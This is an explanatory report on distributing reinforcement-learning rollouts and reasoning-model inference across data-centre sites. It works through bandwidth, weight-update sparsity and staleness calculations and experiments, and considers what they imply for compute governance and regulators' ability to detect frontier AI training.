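# Distributing reinforcement learning and reasoning-model inference across data-centre sites, and the consequences for compute governance

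## How reinforcement learning uses computing power, and why governments watch data centres

Compute governance means controlling or monitoring AI chips and data centres to oversee how companies and states develop artificial intelligence. The idea took hold in the early 2020s, when developers trained the most capable language models in a small number of very large data centres. Since then, developers have shifted more of their computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it according to its scores, and to reasoning models, which produce long passages of working before they answer. Both need far less traffic between machines than the older kind of training. In principle, a developer can therefore spread them over several sites, each of which is one data centre or one campus of buildings joined by short, fast links. A regulator looking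 for a single giant facility could then overlook part of the work. How far this holds in practice depends on what the machines must send each other and how often.

### Pretraining

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of one) from the text before it. Pretraining sets the weights. The chips run the model on a batch of text, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would have improved the predictions. They adjust the weights slightly in that direction and move on to the next batch. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that this took about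 235,000 updates.

One chip would take far too long to do this, so developers divide each batch among thousands of them. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the text. The groups then have to combine their gradients before changing any weights, or the copies would drift apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper that proposes a looser method, describes the standard one as requiring global synchronisation at every step, so one slow or broken group delays the rest. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a bottleneck anywhere leaves the other chips idle. Each exchange covers every weight in the model, and V3 has 671 billion weights. Developers therefore packed their chips close together and wired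 them with the fastest links they could buy.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and generates much of its own training data. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides each cycle into four timed phases. First, rollout workers, the machines that run the current model, attempt a set of tasks. Each complete attempt, including its reasoning and any tool use, is a rollout. A checker then scores the rollouts. Next, the trainer, which may be a separate group of machines or the same ones in a different role, uses the scored rollouts to update the model's weights. Finally, in weight synchronisation, the trainer sends the new weights to the rollout workers, and the cycle starts again.

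Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers that divide 360 exactly. This example uses the settings from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on how it trained a reasoning model from V3. The rollout workers run the model on the question sixteen times, and the attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. One attempt factors 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 to get the correct answer, 24. Another lists the divisors one by one and misses 18. A simple program compares each final answer with the stored one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) Suppose four attempts are right and twelve are wrong.

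DeepSeek's method for turning these marks into a lesson is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It measures each attempt against the others at the same question:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The trainer then shifts the weights in proportion to these numbers, making the tokens in the four right attempts more probable and those in the twelve wrong ones less probable. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +3.9, since a rare success provides more information about what to do differently. If all sixteen had succeeded or all had failed, every advantage would be zero. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the model learns nothing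 from such a group, even though it uses its full share of computing power.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation, judges attempts with the help of a second model, often about as large as the first, that learns to predict scores. GRPO saves memory by doing without that second model. But it often needs many more attempts per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, because it judges each attempt only against the others at the same question. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, give a range from a few attempts per question to hundreds. They also expected the large American laboratories to go on using private variants of the older method, so GRPO indicates the general form of the training at those companies but may be wrong on the details.

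Each update of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the first model in the paper, used 512 attempts at 32 questions. Each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later in training to twice that. The rollout workers produced 8,192 attempts at a time, which the trainer used in sixteen successive batches. By the last batch, the weights had changed fifteen times since the model wrote those attempts, a lag called staleness. To reduce the harm this can do, the trainer compares an attempt's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced it, and limits how much the attempt can count once the two probabilities diverge.

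The whole run took 10,400 updates. With sixteen updates to each round of attempts, the rollout workers needed fresh weights only about 650 times. When the same underlying model was pretrained, the chips had to pool their gradients about 235,000 times. This comparison slightly understates the communication reinforcement learning needed, because the machines inside the trainer still had to exchange gradients at each of the 10,400 updates. DeepSeek did not take advantage of the infrequent weight transfers to spread the work out. Its software ran the phases in turn and cleared each phase's models out of chip memory to make room for the next.

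Reinforcement learning can still be spread across sites, because the sixteen attempts at the divisor problem are independent of one another. A rollout worker needs a recent copy of the weights and a question, and it sends back text, sometimes with the probability of each token. Patel and Kourabi concluded in June 2025 that reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power but does not need it all in one place. They reported that at least one laboratory was already generating training data on chips that would otherwise have been idle between peaks in customer demand.

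Rollouts, the movable part of the work, took roughly 70%, 85% and, where outputs were long, more than 90% of the time of a cycle in the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collected. In their own tests, with shorter answers, the share was 49% to 58%. All of these figures come from systems in which the trainer waits for the rollouts to finish. They are shares of time, and the shares of arithmetic would be different. Epoch AI notes that learning from a token takes about twice as many operations in the backward pass, the step that computes the gradient, as running the model forward over it. Rollouts take longer because they use the chips inefficiently.

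Separating the phases has drawbacks. A few very long attempts can hold up everything else. According to Epoch AI, many systems therefore let the rollout workers continue with weights that are two to five updates old while new ones are on their way. This hides the delay of a slow link but means that attempts are generated with staler weights. The software on the rollout workers and the software in the trainer can also assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical, which distorts the update.

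This matters for governance because reinforcement learning already contributed much to models' gains by mid-2025. Patel and Kourabi wrote at the time that laboratories generally spent little on it compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis, the research firm they write for, later attributed eighteen months of gains in OpenAI's models, up to the GPT-5 series, to post-training and more reinforcement learning on a single pretrained model.

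### What happens when a reasoning model answers

Running a trained model is called inference, and it is the same operation whether the output goes to a customer or to a trainer. It has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. For every token, each layer of the model computes intermediate results that the calculations for later tokens will need, and the chips keep these in memory as the KV cache (for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result). In decode, the model produces its output one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the model, which uses the cache and adds a little to it. Without the cache, the chips would have to reprocess the entire text for every token.

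Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy because it processes many tokens together, whereas decode mostly uses the memory. For each token, the chips must reload the weights and the cache, but they do little arithmetic with them. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on scheduling rollouts, identifies this traffic between memory and processor as the main limit on rollout speed. Operators reduce the problem by decoding many texts at once, so that they share each load of the weights, but every text still has its own cache. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their peak arithmetic speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in pretraining.

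Reasoning models do a much larger share of their work in decode. The maths questions DeepSeek used in reinforcement learning averaged 122 tokens, while the worked maths examples it later kept for another round of training averaged about 6,100. The model generates most of those tokens one at a time, on one set of chips.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each running copy uses several chips, which have to stay together because they pass intermediate results to each other for every token. Separate copies need nothing from each other, so an operator can put one in Ohio and another in Finland. Users receive only the text. Sending a KV cache between sites transfers more data than sending text, and whether it is necessary depends on how the operator divides the work.

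### Three arrangements that share a name

Discussions of "decentralised training" often run together arrangements that have little in common for a regulator.

A large company can link its own data centres. Microsoft has connected one in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta over dedicated fibre, and plans to add more sites. The two are about 700 miles apart, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Microsoft built them so far apart because that was where it could get land and power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a hypothetical pretraining run across 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It argues that large pretraining runs don't need a single contiguous facility, contrary to the common view. When a company links its own sites in this way, each site is still large, and one well-known firm is answerable for all of them.

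A developer can also rent computing power from cloud companies, which sell it by region. A region is a group of data centres in one area, hundreds of kilometres or more from the next group. A developer might keep its trainer in one region and rent rollout workers in two others. This requires no new buildings, and the cloud company holds the usage records. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that cloud companies collect data on their clients' usage and network traffic. They therefore know who is renting large amounts across their facilities, but a customer's total use is harder to track when it rents from several providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls the deliberate splitting of a run among providers to escape oversight "compute structuring".

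Volunteers and small firms also pool machines over the public internet, so a regulator might find no single owner to question. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, and participants come and go. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 pooled machines to produce rollouts for its INTELLECT-2 model. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs of this kind took about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading models.

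Kryś and colleagues want to call the work "distributed" when one party coordinates it and "decentralised" when a community does. Since engineers also call any training on more than one chip distributed, "multi-site training" is a clearer name for training by one organisation across data centres it owns or rents. "Decentralised training" can then mean training on the pooled machines of independent parties. The distinction matters for evidence as much as for law. Microsoft's ability to train over its own fibre is very weak evidence of what strangers with home connections could do, and the small size of volunteer runs so far doesn't show that a well-funded developer renting capacity in four regions would be similarly limited.

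### Why computing power became something to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) is the standard early statement of the case for governing AI through computing power. It was written before reasoning models came into wide use and describes the industry as it was then. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they are public. Chips are physical objects, and a chip running one person's work can't run another's at the same time.

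The paper drew four properties from this. Large-scale AI computing is detectable because it takes tens of thousands of chips, housed in buildings the size of several football fields that need large amounts of power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, large at the time, would draw more than 25 megawatts. Computing power is excludable because whoever holds the chips can refuse access to them. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody can measure talent this way. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML could supply, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. A government that can find, count and withhold chips can learn who is able to build powerful models, influence who builds them, and enforce its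 rules by cutting off access.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that someone might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding one does not reveal what runs on it unless the owner reports it. They also wrote that compute governance works better when using a lot of computing power requires a large data centre, and warned that methods for splitting one training run among several smaller sites would make large data centres less necessary. They estimated that running a single copy of a model took perhaps a few dozen chips. The detectability argument was therefore always strongest for training, but reinforcement learning consists in large part of running copies of a model.

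The assumption that frontier AI work happens at one large site is now in question. Some rules relied on it. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, defined the computing clusters it covered partly by their presence in a single data centre. A looser version of the assumption allows for several sites, as long as they are large, owned by few companies and connected by conspicuous fibre. Epoch AI has this version in mind when it describes such computing power as easy to track. So do the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of supplying a frontier model, even across many locations.

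Reinforcement learning directly challenges the strict version, since rollout workers don't need to be beside the trainer. It only partly challenges the looser one. If sites can be connected by low-bandwidth links, regulators can no longer rely on large fibre projects to reveal them, and the sites themselves can be smaller. But spreading chips across sites doesn't reduce their total number, and somebody still has to buy or rent them.

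## How much data must move between sites, by calculation

A developer can keep its rollout workers at a distant site if new weights reach them before the old ones become too stale to use. Dividing the size of the weight file by the speed of the link gives a first estimate of the delay.

### The bandwidth condition

Workers that go on generating while new weights are on their way produce staler rollouts, so the developer sets a limit on how many updates they may lag behind. They never have to stop as long as

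size of the weight file ÷ bandwidth ≤ staleness allowed × generation time

where generation time is how long the workers take to produce the rollouts for one update. If the limit is one update, the new weights have to arrive while the workers produce one more batch. If the limit is three, the transfer can take as long as three batches, although the trainer then has to skip some versions. Otherwise files would queue up faster than the link could deliver them.

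Longer answers make the condition easier to meet. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of open-source training software, a single batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours. Adding rollout workers makes the condition harder to meet, since twice as many workers finish the batch in about half the time and need their next weights sooner. But extra workers can't shorten the longest single attempt, which takes 11 minutes for 32,768 tokens at 50 tokens per second.

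Workers that do stop for each transfer need a much faster link. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) considers a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of work between transfers. Keeping the chips busy 90% of the time requires sending the model's 14 GB of weights in under six seconds, which takes about 20 gigabits per second (Gbps).

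Standard pretraining has no such slack, because the chips pool their gradients at every update. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights occupy 1,342 GB at two bytes each, and sending them over a 10 Gbps link takes 18 minutes. If the chips had exchanged gradients of that size over such a link at each of the 235,000 pretraining updates, the transfers alone would have taken about eight years. With the whole trainer at one site, the 650 or so weight refreshes in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have taken eight days over the same link, and much of that time could have overlapped with generation. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the number of exchanges in pretraining by changing the training procedure so that sites train separately for many steps and then merge their changes.

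### Sending all the weights

Developers commonly store weights in BF16, a number format that uses two bytes per weight. An 8-billion-parameter model is therefore a 16 GB file, or 128 gigabits, which takes 128 seconds to send at 1 Gbps and 1.3 seconds at 100 Gbps. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with rollout workers in several regions, compares these times with a generation time of 45 seconds. At 100 Gbps, a typical speed inside a data centre, the transfer easily finishes in time. At 1 Gbps it takes too long if the workers may lag by one or two updates, and just finishes in time if they may lag by three. If they may lag by only one, the link must run at 2.8 Gbps or more. The paper puts typical links between regions or cloud providers at 1 to 10 Gbps, so even for a small model, some of these links are fast enough and others are not.

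A model with a trillion parameters is a 2 TB file, which takes about 27 minutes to send at 10 Gbps. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes doing the same job in seconds over the specialised networks inside a data centre. If the workers need ten minutes to generate a batch, the long-distance transfer is fast enough only with a staleness limit of three or more. If they need an hour, a limit of one is enough, and the link could be as slow as 4.4 Gbps. Sending the full weights of a very large model between regions is therefore awkward but sometimes possible.

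The table gives the time to send one full copy of a model's weights in BF16 over a link that carries nothing else. The model sizes up to 70 billion parameters and their transfer times at 100 Gbps match those in slides by Wei (2026), an AuroraRL researcher.

| Parameters | File size | At 1 Gbps | At 10 Gbps | At 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 128 s | 13 s | 1.3 s |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 8.5 min | 51 s | 5.1 s |
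| 70 billion | 140 GB | 19 min | 112 s | 11.2 s |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 3.0 h | 18 min | 107 s |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 4.4 h | 27 min | 160 s |

### Why most weights don't need sending

Developers can usually avoid sending the full file. The trainer keeps and updates a precise copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, FP32, and rounds the values to BF16 to run the model. The rollout workers need only the rounded copy. After a typical reinforcement learning update, about 99% of the weights round to the same value as before.

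BF16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are 1/8,192 apart, or about 0.00012. The workers store the closest value, 0.0200195. If the trainer then lowers the precise weight by 0.000001 at every update, the workers' copy doesn't change for the first 41 updates. At the 42nd, the precise weight passes the midpoint between two BF16 values, and the stored value drops to 0.0198975, where it stays for about 122 updates.

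Other weights of similar size start at different distances from a midpoint, and about one in 122 of them (0.8%) will cross at any one update. A weight already close to a midpoint can cross it with a very small step. Conference material from AI Engineer (2026) adds the same qualification to the common explanation that the steps are smaller than the gap.

The steps are this small because of Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of its recent size, so the step is at most roughly equal to a setting called the learning rate, whether the gradients are large or small. Miahi and Belilovsky prove the bound

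largest step ≤ learning rate × √((1 − β₁) ÷ (1 − β₂))

where β₁ and β₂ control how long Adam remembers past gradients and their sizes. With the values used for DeepSeek's models, 0.9 and 0.95, the largest step is 1.41 times the learning rate. To change a weight's BF16 value from the middle of its rounding interval, a step has to be around 1/256 of the weight. At a learning rate of 0.000003, only weights smaller than about 0.0008 would normally change in one step, and between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models they examined were larger. In practice, even fewer changed, partly because a weight's gradients often alternate in direction and cancel out.

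Ruan and colleagues checked this directly by saving the precise weights of an 8-billion-parameter model before and after an update. Most of the changes were between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Of the weights that changed, 1.27% had a different value in BF16.

Rounding does little to reduce the data that pretraining must move. Ruan and colleagues report pretraining learning rates of around 0.0001, a hundred times higher than in reinforcement learning. A learning rate of that size is most of the gap between neighbouring representable values near 0.02. The chips also have to exchange gradients, and Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradient entries were non-zero even in reinforcement learning.

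### How many weights change

Miahi and Belilovsky call their method PULSE. Its version for rollout workers compares each new BF16 copy with the previous one and sends a sparse update listing the changed weights and their new values. The workers overwrite the old values and get exactly the same file as they would from a full transfer. The trainer's precise copy keeps the small changes that rounding hides, and these add up over later updates.

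They measured five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters over 400 updates each. On average, about 1% of the weights changed per update, and never more than 2%. Ruan and colleagues found 1.1% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 2.6% for one with 8 billion and 1.9% for one with 72 billion. Model size therefore doesn't determine the share. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.6% to 0.7% for a 30-billion-parameter model under each of five varieties of reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3.1, the share fell to 0.5% or less within a few updates.

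The same 30-billion-parameter model provides good evidence that rounding is the cause. The coarser the number format, the fewer of its weights changed at each update: 99.5% in FP32, 2.4% in FP16, 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in FP8. If reinforcement learning adjusted only a few weights at a time, most weights would have stayed the same in FP32 too.

In an earlier and better-known paper, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning changes 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute this higher figure to comparing copies of the model saved further apart. The number of changed weights grows with the interval, but slowly at first. In their tests, more than 98% of weights were still identical after eight updates, so a site with a slow link can skip a few versions and then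 needs only a somewhat larger file.

These shares may not hold under every training method. Miahi and Belilovsky tested only the Adam optimiser, and warn that others, such as Muon, might behave differently. A higher learning rate would also change more weights, but in their experiments rates above 0.000005 made training unstable, which limits how far a developer could raise it.

### The size of a sparse update

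A sparse update must record the position of each changed weight as well as its new value, so when 1% of the weights change, the file shrinks by less than a hundredfold. Hu and colleagues start with two bytes for each value and four for its position. For a model with N weights, of which a fraction ρ have changed, the sparse update takes 6ρN bytes and the full file takes 2N. The sparse update is therefore smaller by a factor of 1/(3ρ), or about 33 when 1% of the weights change. They then compress the values and replace each full position with the distance from the previous changed weight, which reduces the update to about 3.2 bytes per changed weight. A 1% update to an 8-billion-parameter model then takes 256 MB and crosses a 1 Gbps link in about two seconds, compared with 128 seconds for the full weights.

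Miahi and Belilovsky got somewhat better compression when they ran PULSE over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models. Their updates averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, making them about 130 times smaller.

An update size of 5 GB is probably too low for a trillion-parameter model in BF16. At 3.2 bytes per changed weight, 5 GB covers changes to only 0.16% of the weights. An update that size would cross a 10 Gbps link in four seconds. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) scales the PULSE result up to about 15 GB, which would take 12 seconds. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports a measured average of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB model, or 17 seconds. Fireworks sells this kind of training service, and its technique supported the training of Cursor's Composer 2. Hu and colleagues project 31 GB before compression for the 671-billion-parameter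 model, or 25 seconds.

All of these files easily satisfy the bandwidth condition. Even the 31 GB update, sent every ten minutes, averages 0.4 Gbps, and a 1 Gbps line could deliver each update in about four minutes. A regulator therefore couldn't use the lack of high-capacity fibre between two data centres to rule out that they are working on the same reinforcement-learning run.

Sparse updates are much less useful on fast networks, because the trainer still has to find and pack the changes. *Delta Weight Sync*, from the documentation for the open-source training library verl, reports that a sparse update to a 72-billion-parameter model on linked H100 machines takes 12.0 seconds, compared with 36.9 seconds for a full one. But the method is becoming a standard option. NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* describes a version for rollout workers on a separate cluster. Both clusters have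 to start from the same full copy of the model, so the developer still has to get all the weights to the second site once.

### Low-rank adapters

A developer can also shrink the transfer by training fewer numbers. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables called matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the developer might train a matrix A with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and a matrix B with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then uses W + AB. W contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 131,072, or 1/128 as many.

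The rollout workers keep W and receive only A and B, which form the adapter. If the same ratio applied to every matrix in an 8-billion-parameter model, the model would take up 16 GB and its adapter 125 MB, about the size of a sparse update. Smaller models and narrower adapters need less. *Reinforcement learning for LLMs with GRPO and LoRA*, a software tutorial, uses an adapter of a few megabytes. Sending the adapter itself as a sparse update would save little more, because nearly every number in it changes at each update, as Hu and colleagues point out. Their software sends the whole adapter.

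Unlike a sparse update, an adapter limits what the model can learn. Its rank, 16 in the example, is the maximum number of independent directions of change that AB can contain. Mukherjee and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes changes of nearly full rank, even though it leaves most stored weights unchanged, so an adapter can't reproduce those changes exactly. It might still learn the task equally well through different changes, but only a training experiment could show that.

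### What the rollout workers send back

The return traffic is mainly text, since the workers' KV caches can stay where they are. R1-Zero's training gives an upper estimate of the size of this traffic. If all 8,192 attempts in a round had reached the initial limit of 32,768 tokens, they would have contained 268 million tokens. At four bytes to identify each token and four for its probability, that is 2.1 GB, which would take under two seconds to send at 10 Gbps. If the attempts had averaged 6,100 tokens, the length of DeepSeek's later worked examples in maths, the total would have been 0.4 GB.

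Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, can add a good deal to this traffic. In many of their layers, a small component called a router picks a few sub-networks, or experts, to process each token. The workers and the trainer run different software, which can pick different experts for the same token, and the trainer then adjusts parts of the model that didn't produce the text. To prevent this, the workers can send back a record of which experts they used, so that the trainer can use the same ones.

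Suppose a model has 60 such layers and picks 8 of 256 experts in each. One byte can identify an expert, so the record takes 480 bytes per token, sixty times as much as the token and its probability. For 8,192 attempts of 6,100 tokens, the routing data comes to 24 GB, which takes 19 seconds to send at 10 Gbps. This makes the return traffic about as large as a sparse update to a very large model, so a calculation that counts only the outgoing weights would miss about half the total. The traffic is still manageable because attempts finish at different times and each worker can send its results as it goes.

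### Distance

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a site 10,000 kilometres away takes about 0.1 seconds. That is about 0.2% of the time for a 45-second generation and a negligible share of a ten-minute one.

The delay would matter if the machines had to wait for each other at every token. Splitting one copy of a model between those two sites would add at least one round trip per token, or about ten minutes for an answer of 6,100 tokens. Rollout workers avoid this wait because each site runs complete copies of the model.

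Distance indirectly affects bandwidth. Ordinary internet software limits how much data it sends before the other end confirms receipt, and it slows down when data goes missing. Ruan and colleagues note that a single connection over a long route often leaves capacity unused. Several parallel connections recover some of that capacity, but the times in the table are still best cases.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

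The bandwidth condition treats the whole staleness limit as time available for the transfer. In a real run, rollouts also become stale while workers generate them and while the rollouts wait for the trainer. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated rollouts for an 8.3-billion-parameter model and a single Nvidia chip trained it. A typical Mac took 486 seconds per batch, and the trainer discarded rollouts more than three versions old. The full model was 9 GB in the compact format the Macs used, which takes 12 minutes to download on a 100-megabit connection. Three batches take 24 minutes, so full transfers would have met the condition.

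But the typical rollout was already about two versions old when the trainer used it, even though the sparse updates had a median size of only 82 MB and arrived in seconds. Roughly half of that lag built up while rollouts waited in the trainer's own store. New versions came about every ten minutes, so a 12-minute download would have added more than one version of lag and pushed many rollouts to or past the three-version limit. A cautious planner would allow perhaps one of those three versions of lag for the transfer.

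How much staleness a model can tolerate before it learns less also can't be calculated this way. Fireworks acknowledges that fast transfers only keep the lag small and predictable, and that the training algorithm has to cope with what remains. Differences in hardware and number format between the sites widen the gap between the trainer's probability for a token and the one recorded at generation. With identical underlying weights, Miahi found that the two probabilities differed by more than 20% for 6.5% of tokens on the Macs and 3.1% in a conventional setup.

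Missed updates add traffic. A worker can apply a sparse update only to the exact version that came before it, so a worker that misses one must catch up before it can use the next. Systems therefore publish full copies periodically. Hugging Face's software does so every tenth version by default, and the Mac run did so every twentieth. If every site downloaded a full 2 TB copy at every tenth update, the full copies would average 200 GB per update per site, around ten times as much as the sparse updates. Sites can avoid most of this traffic by downloading full copies only when they join or fall behind.

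Cloud companies often charge for data that leaves their networks, and each additional site needs its own copy of every update. Ruan and colleagues found these fees negligible next to the cost of the chips, but they sent sparse updates to small models. Refreshing a trillion-parameter model 650 times would move 1,300 TB to each site if every refresh sent the full model, or about 13 TB if each sent a 20 GB update.

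## Controlled experiments with answers generated at remote sites

The calculations suggest that new weights can reach a distant site within a few updates. Only training experiments can show whether a model learns as well from rollouts that are a few updates old as from fresh ones. Most of these experiments simulate the delay inside one data centre by holding back new weights, and a few use real long-distance links.

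### Correcting for stale rollouts

A stale rollout can mislead the trainer because it reflects what an earlier version of the model tended to write. The usual correction is the importance ratio, which the trainer computes for every token:

ratio = probability of the token under the current weights ÷ its probability under the weights that generated it

Suppose the rollout worker's model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current model gives it 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, meaning the current model would produce that token 1.5 times as often at that point, so the trainer counts it 1.5 times. When the worker has the current weights, every ratio is 1.

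A few very large ratios could dominate an update, so GRPO limits them. For each token it computes

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage of the attempt, and "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The trainer adjusts the weights to raise the average of this quantity over all tokens. A common value for ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

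In the divisor problem, where four of the sixteen attempts were right, each token in a right attempt has an advantage of +1.73. Once its ratio passes 1.2, the expression stays at 2.08, and making the token more probable doesn't increase it further. Each token in a wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Suppose the old model gave one of these tokens a probability of 0.001 and the current model gives it 0.05, a ratio of 50. The unclipped product is −29 and the clipped one is −0.70. The formula takes the lower of the two, so the clip has no effect, and the token contributes 50 times as much to the gradient as it would at a ratio of 1.

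The formula leaves this side open deliberately, to let the model move quickly away from bad answers. But Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, identified it as a major cause of the sudden jumps that made their training runs collapse, particularly with larger models. They added a second bound, δ, for tokens with a negative advantage:

min( min(ratio, δ) × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

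With the team's setting of δ = 4, the token in the example contributes −2.3 instead of −29. That value no longer changes with the ratio, so the token no longer affects the weight update. Any token in a wrong attempt can now affect the weights at most four times as strongly as normal. Training became much more stable, but the gradients of the team's 32-billion-parameter models still grew over time and had to be capped too.

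This correction accounts for staleness only if the probabilities in the ratio's denominator come from the model version that generated the rollout. Many training programs instead recompute them in the trainer just before it starts on a batch. Jaghouar and colleagues did this because the probabilities from their rollout workers' software were numerically unstable. With recomputed probabilities, the ratio measures only how far the weights have moved since the trainer started on the batch and misses any earlier lag.

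Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, measured how much the choice of ratio can affect accuracy. Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems for 100 updates and sent the workers new weights only every 64 or 96 updates. The trainer made one update per batch, so the recomputed ratio was exactly 1 for every token and was never clipped. With an interval of 64, accuracy still ended at 74% to 78%. With an interval of 96, it peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell to between 10% and 28%. When Pan instead weighted each token by a ratio based on the workers' recorded probabilities, capped at 2, accuracy ended at 76% to 79% even with an interval of 96.

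In another of Pan's tests, the corrected method at first scored close to zero because a queue had fed the trainer the same batch for the first 33 updates. After Pan fixed the queue, the method reached 67% to 68%. Published results on how much delay is harmful can therefore depend on software details that a paper may not mention.

### How much delay a model tolerates

Before their run over the internet, Jaghouar and colleagues reproduced a published training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and compared it with runs whose rollouts were up to four steps old. The reward rose along the same path at every delay. This is limited support for the later run, because that run used a model about twenty times larger and a maximum length of 32,000 tokens instead of 2,048. Each step of the later run also contained eight updates, so a delay of two steps meant that rollouts were 16 to 23 updates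 old.

Developers also accept stale rollouts inside one building, to avoid waiting for the longest attempts. In *AReaL*, Fu and colleagues (2025) let the trainer and the workers run continuously and limited how stale the rollouts could become. On maths and coding tasks, their system trained up to 2.77 times faster than synchronous systems with the same number of chips, and the final models were as good or better. The experiments did not directly test the effect of distance, but a developer who has already made training tolerate delay has also done much of the work needed to use a remote site.

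The largest study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the standard set-up, 64 chips generated rollouts and 16 trained the model, so four-fifths of the hardware did work that could be moved to other sites. When new weights arrived, the workers generating rollouts switched to them mid-answer without stopping, and kept the KV cache from the old ones. The trainer paused if it got more than a set number of updates ahead of the workers. Limits of four and eight updates worked equally well for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the team adopted eight. One run with the final method lasted 7,400 updates and 100,000 GPU-hours, and its later scores closely followed a curve fitted to the first half. However, the limit was only a maximum, and workers on a fast local network may usually have had fresher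 weights.

Small numerical differences between the workers' software and the trainer's mattered more than the choice between four and eight. When Khatri and colleagues had both sides compute the model's final layer in FP32, the pass rate at which learning levelled off rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer who mixes chips and software across sites would have to control such differences even if the links between sites were fast.

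In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which delay starts to do harm. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using plain GRPO, and refreshed the workers' weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They also varied the learning rate, because the gap between two versions of a model depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. The table shows how many updates each run completed before it collapsed (its reward suddenly dropped). Both models gave the same results.

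| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 1 millionth | 0.5 millionths | 0.2 millionths | 0.1 millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

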